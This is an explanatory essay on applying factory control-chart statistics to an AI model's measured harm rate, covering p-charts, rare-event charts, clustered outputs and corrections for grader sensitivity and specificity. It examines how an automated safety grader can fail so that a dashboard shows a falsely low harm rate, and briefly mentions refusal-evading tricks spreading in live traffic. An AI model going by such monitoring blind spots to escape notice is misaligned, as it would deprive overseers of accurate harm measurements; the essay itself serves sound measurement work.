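# Sudden drops in measured AI harm rates: grader error or real improvement, and what factory inspection teaches

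## Defect charts, harm rates and the warning about low points

An AI model's harm rate is the share of its sampled outputs that are harmful. A widely used model produces far more text than people can read, so developers usually rely on an automated grader to mark each output harmful or acceptable. The grader is most often a second language model with a written rubric. Developers plot the measured harm rate week by week, and a drop suggests that the model has become safer.

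Factories have plotted a similar line for about a century. Their inspectors check a batch of items and add the fraction that are defective to a chart. The teaching on these charts includes a warning that an unusually low point more often comes from a fault in the inspection than from an improvement in the product. Whether the same holds for a harm rate depends on how these charts work and on the assumptions behind them.

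### How a p-chart works

Walter Shewhart, who worked on the reliability of telephone equipment at Bell Labs, proposed the control chart in a one-page memo in May 1924. Engineers there had found that adjusting a process after every bad result made it worse, and they needed a rule for when to react. The p-chart is the form of Shewhart's chart for inspections with only two outcomes. Montgomery notes in *Control Charts for Attributes*, a chapter of a standard textbook on quality control, that many product characteristics have no convenient numerical scale, so inspectors sort items into those that conform to the specification and those that do not. The older word for an item that does not conform is "defective".

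Suppose a factory inspects 400 parts every day, and over several weeks 5% of them turn out defective. An average day then brings 20 defective parts. Few days will bring exactly 20, even if nothing in the factory changes, just as 400 tosses of a fair coin seldom give exactly 200 heads. How far the daily fraction strays by luck depends on the long-run fraction p and the sample size n: its standard deviation is √(p(1−p)/n). The chart has a centre line at p and control limits three standard deviations to either side, at

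p ± 3·√(p(1−p)/n).

With p = 0.05 and n = 400, the standard deviation is 0.0109, or 1.1 percentage points, which puts the limits at about 1.7% and 8.3%. A day with 7 to 33 defective parts falls between them, while a day with 6 falls below the lower control limit.

When samples differ in size, p has to be the total number of defective items divided by the total number inspected. Averaging the daily percentages gives the wrong answer, and the error can be large. Bazargan (2018), in *Statistical methods in Quality Control*, sets an exercise with five batches whose percentages average 7.9%, although only 3.6% of all the parts are defective. The average is too high because a batch of 75 parts with a 20% defect rate counts as much as a batch of 1,200.

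Minitab's statistics software guide, *Interpret the key results for P Chart*, explains that the space between the limits is the amount of variation to expect. A point outside the limits is a reason to look for an assignable cause, meaning a specific change that someone could identify. The textbook chapter *Shewhart Control Charts in Phase I* gives the example of Patrick Nolan, aged eleven, who for about five weeks recorded when his school bus arrived and noted anything odd about the morning. Two mornings fell above the upper limit on his chart, and his notes showed that the bus's door opener had broken on one of them.

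Western Electric, which made telephone equipment for the Bell System, published a handbook on these methods in 1956. It presents the three-standard-deviation rule as an economic compromise between searching for causes that don't exist and failing to search for ones that do. If the readings follow a bell curve, about one point in 370 falls outside the limits by chance. The handbook also gives tests for patterns inside the limits. For instance, eight points in a row on the same side of the centre line count as a signal. The cause has then probably been at work for the whole run and possibly longer, so the signal can come well after the change.

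When the formula gives a negative lower limit, SAS, another statistics package, replaces it with zero, according to its manual page *PCHART Statement*. No fraction can fall below zero, so no single point can signal a drop on a chart with small samples or a very low p.

### The assumption that inspection stays the same

The formula comes from the binomial distribution, which also describes the number of heads in a series of coin tosses. It holds if every item is equally likely to be defective, the items are independent of one another, and every sample is inspected in the same way.

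The condition about inspection is easy to overlook because the formula has no term for the inspector. Strictly, p is the fraction of items that inspectors reject. If they start to reject fewer of the same parts, the point on the chart falls just as it would if the parts had improved, and no calculation on the plotted fractions can distinguish the two cases.

Pass-or-fail inspection makes this worse because it doesn't record how severe each fault is. Suppose a rule rejects any part with a scratch longer than two millimetres. An inspector who becomes slightly more lenient will change few verdicts if most scratches are far from that limit, but can lower the defect rate substantially if many are close to it. A chart of scratch lengths would show how many are close, whereas a p-chart shows only the share of parts that failed.

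### The warning, and a case on the other side

Douglas Montgomery's *Introduction to Statistical Quality Control* (2005) warns that when the fraction of defective items falls below a positive lower control limit, the cause is more often badly calibrated test equipment or poorly trained inspectors than a sustained improvement in quality.

This claim is about relative frequency, so it allows that some low points are real. It is a judgement about factories and does not follow from the mathematics of the chart, which would be the same if inspectors never erred. A plausible reason is that manufacturing processes seldom improve by themselves, while inspection can lapse without anyone intending it. Tools wear and materials vary, and when quality does rise sharply, somebody has usually worked for it and expects to see the result. If that is the reason, it applies only partly to AI, because one reason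 developers retrain their models is to lower the harm rate, and real improvements may be much more common than on a settled production line.

The Western Electric handbook is more even-handed. Its section on the meaning of a p-chart (B-9.4) gives two explanations, without ranking them, for a change in level on a chart of defectives. Either the percentage of bad product has changed, or "We are not calling the same things defective as before". The handbook tells the reader to check both, whether the level has risen or fallen. It also treats the inspector as an ordinary possible cause, listing a change in an inspector's technique alongside machine settings and materials among the things that can shift the centre of a chart of measured averages.

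There are also textbook cases in which analysts took low points at face value. Bazargan retells one from Eugene Grant and Richard Leavenworth's quality control manual, about a part of an electrical device. The factory set its centre line for July at 0.65% rejected. On four days in the first half of the month (the 7th, 9th, 10th and 13th), the fraction rejected fell below that day's lower limit. On two of those days, inspectors rejected only one part out of more than 2,000. But on the 17th they rejected 77 out of 2,619, or 2.9%, far above the upper limit. The rate for the whole month was 0.64%, almost the same as the centre line, so the low days did not mark a lasting improvement.

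The August average, 0.51%, became the new centre line for September. Two points in September fell below the lower limit, and eleven in a row, from the 7th to the 19th, fell below the centre line. Over the month inspectors rejected 177 of 65,978 parts, or 0.27%. Bazargan takes the run as confirmation that quality had reached a new, better level, and the factory lowered its centre line again for October.

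The September reading is much stronger than the July one because it lasted. Persistence is good evidence against luck and against a passing disturbance. It is weaker evidence against a change in inspection, because an inspector who has come to accept a borderline flaw will keep passing it day after day, and the chart for that month would look the same. The figures establish that the rejected fraction fell by about half from August to September, but concluding that the parts improved requires assuming that inspection stayed the same.

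### From inspectors to graders

In AI, a model's output takes the place of the manufactured item, the grader replaces the inspector, the rubric replaces the specification, and the harm rate replaces the defect rate. Developers can plot the weekly harm rate on a p-chart and calculate the limits with the same formula. They also rely on the same assumption about inspection, so they need to distinguish the measured harm rate, which the grader reports, from the true harm rate, which a perfect judge would have found in the same outputs. Nobody has a perfect judge, so in practice careful human labels stand in for one.

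A grader's sensitivity is the probability that it flags a truly harmful output, and its specificity is the probability that it passes a truly acceptable one. A grader with a sensitivity of 90% flags, on average, 90 of every 100 harmful outputs and misses the other 10. If its sensitivity falls to 60%, it will flag only 60 of every 100, and the measured harm rate will drop even though the model behaves as badly as before.

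A rise in the grader's specificity also lowers the measured rate, so the factory warning needs some care here. If a grader has been flagging ordinary questions about medicine doses as dangerous and its developer corrects the rubric, the measured rate falls because the grading has improved, even though the model is no safer. A drop that comes from the grader may therefore mean that an old fault has been fixed. Whether the grader has become better or worse, the points before and after the change do not belong on the same chart, because it no longer classifies the same things as harmful.

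A harm rate also depends on which outputs the grader receives. Some rates are measured on a sample of live traffic, others on responses to a fixed set of red-team prompts, which testers write to provoke harmful outputs and give to each new version of the model. A rate on live traffic is closer to the harm that people encounter, but it changes with what users ask. If fewer users request dangerous things in August, the true harm rate falls that month even if the model hasn't changed. Using a fixed set of prompts rules out that explanation. However, a rate of 5% on prompts chosen for their difficulty may correspond to a tiny rate in ordinary use, and an improvement on those prompts may not extend to others.

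The p-chart's other assumptions can also fail, in different ways for live traffic and fixed prompt sets. Live requests come in clumps, as when one user tries fifty versions of the same question or a trick for getting round a model's refusals spreads in a few days. The harm rate can then vary more than the binomial formula allows, and a point may fall outside the limits without any change in the model or the grader. With a fixed prompt set, the rate tends to vary less than the formula predicts. In the extreme case, 50 prompts out of 1,000 always draw a harmful output and the other 950 never do. The rate is then exactly 5% on every run, but the formula puts the limits at about 2.9% and 7.1%. A fall to 4% would lie within those limits, even though the verdict on at least ten prompts would have changed. Real prompt sets are less extreme, but the same tendency remains wherever some prompts are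 consistently more likely than others to draw harmful outputs.

A developer whose measured harm rate has just dropped below the lower limit is in much the same position as the factory in September. The model may have improved, the grader may have changed what it labels harmful, or, on live traffic, users may have made fewer harmful requests. In factories, according to Montgomery, faulty inspection is the more likely explanation. Is that also true when the inspector is a language model, and what would the developer have to check to find out?

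## When a low reading is more than chance

The developer first checks whether luck alone could have produced the drop. A point below the lower control limit on a p-chart is supposed to be unlikely to occur by luck, but many harm rates are so low that the chart has no usable lower limit. When it has one, the textbook formula often puts it too close to the centre line.

### How many outputs a lower limit needs

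The lower limit lies above zero only if the long-run rate p is larger than three standard deviations, that is, if p > 3·√(p(1−p)/n). Squaring both sides and solving for the sample size gives

n > 9(1−p)/p.

A reading can fall below the lower limit only if each sample contains more than 441 outputs at a harm rate of 2%, 8,991 at 0.1%, or 89,991 at 0.01%. When the harm rate p is small, the sample size n must roughly satisfy np > 9, so a developer has to expect about nine harmful outputs in an ordinary sample. Benneyan (2001), in *Design, Use, and Performance of Statistical Control Charts for Clinical Process Improvement*, gives the same condition for hospital charts of infections and drug errors, and finds it ironic that "better processes require more data to control them". A hospital that halves its infection rate needs twice as many patients per point to see the next improvement, and a developer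 likewise needs larger samples as its model becomes safer.

A sample that barely meets the condition is not much use. With 442 outputs at a rate of 2%, the limit is so close to zero that only a week with no harmful outputs falls below it. To put the limit at half the old rate, so that about half of the readings fall below it once the rate halves, n has to be four times as large: 1,764 outputs at 2%, and 35,964 at 0.1%.

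Suppose a developer samples 2,000 outputs a week from a model with a true harm rate of 0.1%, and the grader makes no mistakes. The average sample contains two harmful outputs. The probability that a week's sample contains none, so that the measured rate falls to zero, is 0.999^2000, or 13.5%. This should happen about seven times a year with no change in the model. The probability of two such weeks in a row is 1.8%. On a bell curve, a point has a 0.135% probability of falling below an ordinary lower control limit by luck, and it takes four weeks in a row with no harmful outputs to be less likely than that.

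### Charts for rare harms

One remedy is to calculate the limit from the binomial distribution itself instead of the bell curve. The developer finds the largest count of harmful outputs for which chance would produce that many or fewer at most 0.135% of the time. At a rate of 0.1%, a count of zero meets this condition once the sample reaches 6,605 outputs. That is about a quarter fewer than the p-chart formula requires, but still more than three weeks of data for the developer above.

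A second remedy is the g-chart, which doesn't use fixed samples. It plots the number of acceptable outputs between one harmful output and the next, so higher points are better. Benneyan recommends it for rates below about 1%. With a harm rate of 0.1%, the average gap is about 1,000 outputs, and a gap of more than 6,600 is as unlikely as a point below an ordinary lower limit. The signal comes as soon as the gap passes that length, so the developer doesn't have to wait for the next harmful output.

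The cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, also uses long stretches that contain a few harmful outputs. It keeps a running score of the evidence that the rate has fallen to a value chosen in advance. *Comparison of control charts for monitoring clinical performance using binary data* (Neuburger, Walker and colleagues, 2017) gives the formula for yes-or-no outcomes. If the baseline harm rate is 1% and a developer wants to detect a fall to about half of that, each acceptable output adds 0.0050 to the score because it is slightly more probable at the lower rate. Each harmful output subtracts 0.688 because it is about half as probable at the lower rate. The score starts at zero and never goes below it.

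At the baseline rate, a typical 100 outputs add 0.50 to the score for the 99 acceptable ones and subtract 0.69 for the harmful one, so the score keeps falling back to zero. If the rate halves, only one output in 200 is harmful, so a typical 200 outputs add 1.00 and subtract 0.69, and the score rises by about 0.3. The chart signals when the score passes a threshold, and a threshold of 3.25 gives about one false signal in 14,500 outputs. Starting from zero, the score would reach that threshold after 649 acceptable outputs in a row, or after a longer run with a few harmful ones.

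Neuburger and colleagues set up several kinds of chart to give false signals about equally often, then calculated how many patients each would need, on average, to detect a fall in an event rate from 1% to 0.5%. The CUSUM needed about 1,500 and the g-chart 2,400. A p-chart with 200 patients per point could not detect the fall because its lower limit was zero. With 500 patients per point, it needed about 5,000 patients. Its lower limit is still zero at that size, so the signal has to come from patterns inside the limits, such as a run of points below the centre line. These figures assume that the baseline is known exactly and that cases are independent. They also grow as events become rarer, so at a baseline of 0.1%, a CUSUM with the same threshold would need roughly ten times as many outputs to detect a halving.

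Benneyan also suggests using a run of eight points below the centre line as a signal when a chart has no lower limit. This rule works less well when most samples contain no events. With 500 outputs a week and a harm rate of 0.1%, 61% of weeks have no harmful output, so any eight consecutive weeks have a 1.8% chance of being all zeros. That is more than ten times the chance that a single point falls below an ordinary lower limit when the rate hasn't changed.

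### Outputs that share a prompt, a user or an attack

All of these calculations assume that outputs are independent, but live requests come in clusters of related requests, and a tester may sample ten answers to every prompt. Two outputs from the same cluster or prompt tend to be both harmful or both acceptable, so the second adds less information than an unrelated output would.

Survey statisticians handle this by multiplying the variance by the design effect, which Leslie Kish introduced for samples of people who live close together. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives the design effect as 1 + ρ(m − 1), where m is the average number of outputs in a group and ρ is the correlation between two outputs from the same group.

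Suppose a developer draws 400 new prompts every week, samples ten outputs for each, and has a long-run harm rate of 2%. If ρ is 0.5, then when one answer to a prompt is harmful, any other answer to that prompt has a 51% chance of being harmful, compared with 2% for an answer to a random prompt. The variance is then 1 + 0.5 × 9 = 5.5 times the binomial variance, so the standard deviation is 2.35 times as large. For 4,000 outputs, this correction moves the lower limit from 1.34% to 0.44%.

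A reading of 1% is clearly a signal under the first limit but not under the second. With the corrected standard deviation, chance would produce a reading that low about one week in 40. The 4,000 outputs contain as much information as 727 independent ones. The sample needed for a positive lower limit is also 5.5 times larger, rising from 441 to about 2,430 at a rate of 2%, and from 8,991 to about 49,450 at 0.1%.

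The correction is right only because the prompts are new each week. If the developer reuses the same 400 prompts, the binomial limits are probably too wide already, as with any fixed prompt set, and the correction would widen them further.

The correlation of 0.5 is an illustration, and a real one has to come from the data. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which social scientists use for the same problem. These adjust to the correlation in the data, so each group counts as one observation if its outputs always agree, and the result is the usual formula if they are unrelated. The software package *evalci* (2026) gets a similar result by redrawing whole groups at random many times and using the spread of the resulting rates as the margin of error.

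Both methods need plenty of groups. *GYROval* cites about 50 as the usual minimum for clustered standard errors, which tend to be too small below that number. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues more broadly against bell-curve margins of error for tests with fewer than a few hundred data points. Four hundred prompts are enough by either standard. Live traffic can fall short even with tens of thousands of conversations a week, because a dozen users may account for nearly all the harmful outputs, and the harm rate drops if two of them lose interest.

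### Limits from the variation in past readings

A developer can also set limits from how much the weekly rate has varied in the past, instead of from theory. The Western Electric handbook describes this method for p-charts whose points each combine very large amounts of data. The engineer treats each percentage as a single measurement and finds the size of its difference from the previous one, called the moving range. The average moving range divided by 1.128 estimates the standard deviation, and the limits are three standard deviations above and below the average percentage. The handbook recommends calculating them from a period without unusual trouble. It advises against using them to control a process directly, because they include the variation from many small causes in that period and so reveal only broad shifts.

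*Prime Charts for Count Data with Very Large Subgroups*, a chapter of an online textbook, charts the share of patients seen within four hours in English emergency departments over 20 weeks, with about 280,000 attendances a week. The average is 95.3%. With samples that large, the p-chart's binomial formula puts the limits only 0.12 percentage points from the average, and 16 of the 20 weeks fall outside them. Limits calculated from the moving ranges are about 1.3 points from the average, and all 20 weeks fall inside them. The binomial formula allows for chance in which patients wait too long, but not for busy weeks, staff shortages or bad weather. A company that grades hundreds of thousands of outputs a week would have the same problem, and nearly every week would look like a change in the model.

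Donald Wheeler, a consulting statistician, would use moving-range limits for almost all counts, plotted on an XmR chart (X for the individual value, mR for the moving range). In *What About Charts for Count Data?*, he points out that the p-chart's theoretical limits are only as good as the binomial assumptions behind them. The moving-range limits nearly match the theoretical ones when those assumptions hold, and are still right when the assumptions fail and the theoretical limits are wrong. Wheeler adds in *What About p-Charts?* (2011) that the XmR chart is the only safe choice for anyone who can't judge whether the data should be binomial.

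The criticism applies fully to live traffic, where the assumptions fail. But XmR limits have weaknesses too. A reader of Wheeler's 2011 column objected that they depend on the order of the data. When neighbouring points are similar, the moving ranges are small and the limits come out too narrow. Another reader replied, correctly, that control charts are meant to depend on order in time, but that doesn't help a developer whose harm rate stays high for two months while an attack circulates and then settles at a lower level. The limits also require many readings. Benneyan asks for at least 25 to 35 points before anyone concludes that a process is stable, which takes half a year or more with weekly readings. Few developers leave both the model and the grader unchanged for that long.

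The XmR chart does not solve the problem of rare harms either. In a reply to readers of *So You Want to Use a p-Chart?*, Wheeler (2021) says the chart needs an average of at least one event per period, but 500 outputs at a harm rate of 0.1% produce an average of only 0.5. Wheeler also says that CUSUM charts detect changes more slowly than XmR charts. In calculations by Neuburger and colleagues, however, the CUSUM was faster than the p-chart for every change they tried. An XmR chart behaves much like a p-chart on truly binomial data, so Wheeler's claim is hard to reconcile with their results.

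David Laney, a quality engineer, combined the two approaches in the p′-chart (pronounced "p prime"). It keeps the binomial formula but multiplies the width of the limits by a factor, σ_z, that measures how large the variation between past readings is relative to what the formula predicts. Laney points out that if the data are binomial, the factor is 1 and the result is an ordinary p-chart. For the emergency departments, the factor is between 10 and 11. In the example with ten outputs per prompt, it would be about 2.35, and a developer with enough past weeks of data could calculate it without estimating the correlation. The p′-chart is probably the best default for a harm rate with large weekly samples.

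The binomial limits are still worth calculating, because readings that vary too little can also reveal a problem. Wheeler credits the statistician David Chambers with the story of a factory whose defect rate always stayed between 8% and 10%, although its p-chart had limits of 4% and 15%. Chance alone should have scattered the points more widely. The head inspector was falsifying the figures because people at the plant believed management would close it if the rate ever went above 10%.

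### Charts that watch only for rises

Some charts deliberately have no lower limit. The Western Electric handbook allows a shop to leave it off a p-chart once defects have settled at an economically low level and nobody expects further improvement, on the grounds that a limit belongs on a chart only if someone should act when a point crosses it. According to Reynolds, who works on charts for proportions, most users mainly want to detect an increase in defects, and a decrease matters when they need to document an improvement. *A New p-Control Chart with Measurement Error Correction* (2022) sets its lower limit to zero on the assumption that a process that goes wrong can only produce more defects. This is an odd choice for a method meant to deal with measurement error, because such error can also lower the recorded rate.

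A safety dashboard that alerts only on rises likewise has no lower limit. Suppose it tracks 4,000 independent outputs a week with a measured harm rate of 2%, which puts the upper limit at 2.66%. The grader then starts missing half the harmful outputs it used to flag. The reading drops to 1%, well below where a lower limit would have been, and the dashboard sends no alert.

The upper limit has also lost most of its usefulness. Before the fault, the true harm rate had to rise by a third for the average reading to reach 2.66%, but now the true rate has to rise to 2.66 times its old level. If the model became twice as harmful, the average reading would return to 2%, the level everyone expects.

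Recalculating the centre line from recent weeks would restore some of that protection, since an average of 1% lowers the upper limit to 1.47%. But it would also make the faulty grader's results the baseline for later readings. When someone repaired the grader, the measured rate would return to 2% and trigger the first alert of the episode, even though the AI's behaviour had not worsened.

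## How grading errors enter the measured rate, and how far they can be corrected

In the dashboard example, the faulty grader missed harmful outputs but raised no false alarms. Real graders make both kinds of mistake. False alarms limit how far the measured rate can fall when a model becomes safer and how well a correction can recover the true harm rate.

### The misclassification formula

Suppose a share p of a model's outputs is truly harmful. A grader with sensitivity Se flags a fraction Se of these, which adds Se·p to the measured rate. The remaining share, 1 − p, is acceptable, and a grader with specificity Sp wrongly flags a fraction 1 − Sp of it. Together these give

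measured rate = Se·p + (1 − Sp)(1 − p).

The same formula can take the form

measured rate = (1 − Sp) + (Se + Sp − 1)·p,

which is a straight line. It starts at 1 − Sp, the false-alarm floor, which is the measured rate of a model that does no harm at all. It then rises by Se + Sp − 1 points for every percentage point of true harm. Statisticians call this slope Youden's index, or J. A perfect grader has a J of 1. A grader with a J of 0 flags harmful and acceptable outputs equally often, so its readings contain no information about harm.

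When harm is rare, false alarms distort the measured rate much more than misses do, because nearly all outputs are acceptable and any of them could be wrongly flagged. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest uses a language model to label a daily sample of posts and estimate the share of views that go to content against its policies. If 0.1% of views go to such content and the model wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of all flags are false and the measured rate is nearly twice the true one. Missing a tenth of the violations would, on its own, lower the measured rate by a tenth.

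Misses lower the measured rate and false alarms raise it, so they can partly cancel. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) checked a grader that decided whether recommended items existed in a catalogue. The grader made 24 mistakes, but 8 were in one direction and 16 in the other, so the rate was off by only 4 percentage points. Fixing only the 8 would have left fewer mistakes but doubled the error in the rate.

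### Two graders with similar charts

Suppose two developers each grade 4,000 independent outputs a week, and their p-charts look almost the same. Grader A raises many false alarms about a fairly safe model, while Grader B raises very few about a more harmful one.

| | Grader A | Grader B |
|---|---|---|
| True harm rate | 0.5% | 2% |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 90% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 99.95% |
| False-alarm floor | 1.5% | 0.05% |
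| Average measured rate | 1.94% | 1.85% |
| Lower control limit | 1.29% | 1.21% |
| Measured rate if sensitivity halves | 1.72% | 0.95% |
| Measured rate if true harm halves | 1.72% | 0.95% |
| Measured rate if all harm disappears | 1.50% | 0.05% |
| Measured rate if two in three false alarms stop | 0.95% | 1.82% |

Grader A flags about 78 outputs a week, and about 60 of those are acceptable. If its sensitivity halves, it flags only about 9 fewer outputs a week, and the measured rate stays well inside the limits. Even if the model stops producing harmful outputs, the average measured rate falls only to 1.5%, because the grader still flags acceptable outputs, and just 13% of weeks fall below the lower limit.

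Of the changes in the table, only a rise in specificity from 98.5% to 99.5% takes Grader A's reading clearly below the limit. Montgomery's warning applies because the inspection has changed, but in this case it has improved.

Grader B's chart signals both when the grader fails and when the model improves, but it doesn't show which happened. The average measured rate is 0.949% if the grader's sensitivity halves and 0.9495% if the true harm rate halves. A developer would need nearly 400 million outputs just to reduce the measured rate's standard deviation to the size of that difference.

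A safer model can push readings below the lower limit reliably only if the limit lies above the false-alarm floor. With m for the average measured rate, this requires

n > 9·m(1 − m)/(J·p)².

For a perfect grader, this only requires the lower limit to be positive, which takes more than 1,791 outputs at a harm rate of 0.5%. Grader A needs about 8,755 outputs, and even then only about half of the readings would fall below the limit after all harm had disappeared.

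A reading well under the false-alarm floor is strong evidence that the grader or the samples changed, because a safer model alone would very rarely produce one. Chance can put a reading slightly under the floor, but if Grader A's model became perfectly safe, a reading of 0.95% or less would occur only about 0.15% of the time, roughly as often as a point falls below an ordinary lower control limit by chance.

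The acceptable outputs have to be comparable too. Dobi and colleagues report that most of their labeller's false alarms concern borderline posts, and few concern plainly harmless ones. If the same is true of a harm grader, a retrained model that writes fewer borderline answers will set off fewer false alarms, and the floor will fall without any change to the grader. The rule is therefore strongest when the model has not changed. After retraining, a measured rate below the old floor shows that something besides the number of harmful outputs has changed, but that could be how often the model writes borderline answers.

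### Control limits when inspectors make mistakes

Kenneth Case, a professor of industrial engineering, studied this problem for factories in *The p Control Chart Under Inspection Error* (1980). *The Application of Multinomial Control Charts for Inspection Error* (Chen, Chang and Chen, 2011) describes the three charts that Case compared. One has limits based on a target defect rate, as if inspectors made no mistakes. Another has limits based on inspectors' error-prone data, as in the table above. The third, Case's compensating chart, starts with the target limits and applies the misclassification formula to the centre line and both limits.

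For Grader A, the target chart has limits of 0.17% and 0.83% around a target of 0.5%. The average reading is 1.94%, so almost every week would exceed the upper limit. The lower limit would also be useless, because even a harmless model would average 1.5%. The limits from error-prone data are 1.29% and 2.60%, and the compensating limits are 1.65% and 2.24%.

Case judged the charts by their operating-characteristic curves, which give the probability that a point falls inside the limits at each true defect rate. The compensating chart did best, and its narrower limits make it more sensitive. If Grader A's model stopped producing harm, about 75% of weeks would fall below the compensating chart's lower limit, compared with 13% on the ordinary chart.

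But the compensating limits allow only for the scatter a perfect inspector would produce, and Grader A's false alarms add more. About one week in six would fall outside the limits even if nothing had changed. Grader B adds little scatter, and its compensating limits of 1.25% and 2.45% are close to the ordinary ones. The method seems best suited to inspection where false alarms are few compared with real defects, which may not be the case when a grader looks for rare harms.

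Case also considered error rates that change in proportion to the true defect rate. If inspectors miss a larger share of defects when defects are rare, the measured rate falls faster than the true one, so a modest improvement looks large.

Ignoring inspection error can make a chart give far more false signals than planned. Chen and colleagues simulated inspectors who sort a product into three classes of translucence and mistakenly put 5% to 10% of the items in each class into a neighbouring one. A chart with a planned false-signal rate of 5% had an actual rate of 65% when it was not adjusted for these errors. Adjusting the expected share of items in each class reduced the rate to 4.4%. Correcting the observed counts instead reduced it only to 18.7%, probably because the correction magnifies random scatter and the chart's limit was not adjusted for that.

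Developers can also reduce the number of grading errors. *An np-control chart for inspection errors and repeated classifications* (2011) reports that classifying each item several times reduces the effect of mistakes. If Grader A gave three independent verdicts on every output and the majority decided, its false-alarm floor would fall from 1.5% to 0.07% and its sensitivity would rise to 97%. But a language model's verdicts on the same output are rarely independent. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found one judge, Gemma 4 31B, so consistent that a single run per answer was enough. Repeating the question would therefore mostly have repeated its errors. Combining different models is more promising. Dobi and colleagues found that, in one policy area, a majority vote of language models had a false-alarm rate as low as that of any single model tested, and missed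 fewer violations than the models that tied with it.

### Running the formula backwards

Solving the misclassification formula for p gives

true rate = (measured rate + Sp − 1)/(Se + Sp − 1).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It subtracts the false-alarm rate from the measured rate and divides the result by J. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) states the formula for a model's failure rate, which corresponds directly to a harm rate.

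Other papers estimate the share of correct answers, which swaps sensitivity and specificity. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70% for correct answers. As a detector of bad answers, the same judge has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 90%, and J is unchanged. Anyone who copies the original numbers into a harm-rate calculation without swapping them will subtract a floor of 30% instead of 10%.

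The correction works when the error rates are right. Grader A's usual reading of 1.94% becomes (1.94% − 1.5%)/0.885, or 0.5%. When the grader's specificity rises to 99.5%, the reading falls to 0.95%, and correcting it with the old error rates gives −0.62%. A harm rate can't be negative, so this result is a warning that the old error rates no longer fit.

Some procedures hide this warning by limiting the corrected rate to the range from 0 to 1. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents stay within the boundaries they were given, does this when correcting for a judge that flags too many violations. The same rule would turn Grader A's −0.62% into a harm rate of zero, so a mismatch between the grader and its error rates would look like a perfectly safe model. More cautiously, *ScopeBench* gives the uncorrected estimate as its main result and treats the corrected one as a check.

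A negative value can also come from poor estimates of the error rates. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* estimated one of the two error rates for a film catalogue from only three human-labelled examples, and three of the four corrected rates for that catalogue fell below zero. A developer who gets a negative harm rate therefore needs to check how many human labels the error rates are based on before concluding that the grader has changed.

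A plausible corrected value can still be wrong. When Grader B's sensitivity halves, the formula corrects its reading of 0.95% to an estimated true rate of 1.0%, the same result as when the harm rate really halves. The formula treats the grader's error rates as fixed, so every change in the reading appears as a change in the model.

For the same reason, correcting a whole p-chart cannot show whether a drop is real. *A New p-Control Chart with Measurement Error Correction* divides the variance of each corrected reading by J², so the limits spread out along with the readings. If the developer uses the same Se and Sp throughout, the correction only relabels the vertical axis, and a point falls below the corrected limit exactly when it fell below the original one. Grader A's lower limit of 1.29%, for example, becomes −0.24% on the new scale.

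### How precise a correction can be

The corrected rate depends on three estimates: the measured rate, the sensitivity and the specificity. Each has its own sampling error. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the result, which in terms of a harm rate is

[m(1 − m)/n + p²·Se(1 − Se)/n₁ + (1 − p)²·Sp(1 − Sp)/n₀]/(Se + Sp − 1)².

Here n is the number of graded outputs, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of harmful and acceptable outputs in the calibration set, which both people and the grader have labelled. Dividing by the square of J makes the corrected rate much less precise when the grader is weak. It multiplies the variance by 1.3 for Grader A, by 4 for a grader with a J of 0.5, and by 100 for one with a J of 0.1.

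When harm is rare, most of the uncertainty in the corrected rate comes from uncertainty about specificity, the share of acceptable outputs that the grader correctly passes. Suppose Grader A's developer has labels for 100 harmful outputs and 1,000 acceptable ones. The 95% interval around the true rate of 0.5% then runs from about −0.5% to 1.5%, and uncertainty about the false-alarm rate accounts for three-quarters of the variance. Dobi and colleagues reach the same conclusion in practice, and plan their human checks to include enough acceptable posts.

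Calibration sets are often too small to correct a low harm rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a grader to decide whether pairs of comments on a scientific paper made the same point. In the calibration set, the grader was wrong about 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs, a false-alarm rate of 3.2%. By a standard calculation, the 95% interval for that rate runs from about 1% to 9%. The study properly carried this uncertainty into its final intervals by redrawing both the papers and the error rates 10,000 times. But the same uncertainty in a harm grader's false-alarm rate would be much larger than a harm rate of 1%.

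Lee and colleagues tested their corrected 95% intervals on simulated data with 1,000 graded answers and 200 human labels. These intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time, while intervals around the uncorrected rate almost never did. The researchers then applied the method to data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The corrected intervals again contained the true value at least 95% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

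When human labels are limited, it may be better to estimate the harm rate from the labels alone than to use them to correct a grader. Lee and colleagues derive the condition under which a corrected grader gives a more precise estimate. None of the seven graders they tested on Chatbot Arena met this condition, but GPT-4.1-mini did on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares the Rogan–Gladen correction with prediction-powered inference. In prediction-powered inference, humans label a random subset of the outputs being measured, and the grader's overall rate is adjusted by the difference between the human and grader rates on that subset. A tuned version gives the grader's verdicts less weight when they predict the human labels poorly. Chen and colleagues prove that, in large samples, prediction-powered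 inference has the smaller variance when the human labels come from the batch being measured. Assuming unlimited grader verdicts, their formulas give the following numbers for Graders A and B.

| Method | Human labels needed, Grader A | Human labels needed, Grader B |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 39,000 | 1,400 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 31,000 | 1,300 |
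| Tuned prediction-powered inference | 8,000 | 1,300 |

Each column gives the number of human labels needed for equal precision. With Grader B, that number is about a seventh of what it is without a grader. With Grader A, the Rogan–Gladen correction needs almost four times as many labels as ignoring the grader, because it requires estimating a false-positive rate three times as high as the harm rate. Even the tuned method needs only about a fifth fewer labels than ignoring Grader A.

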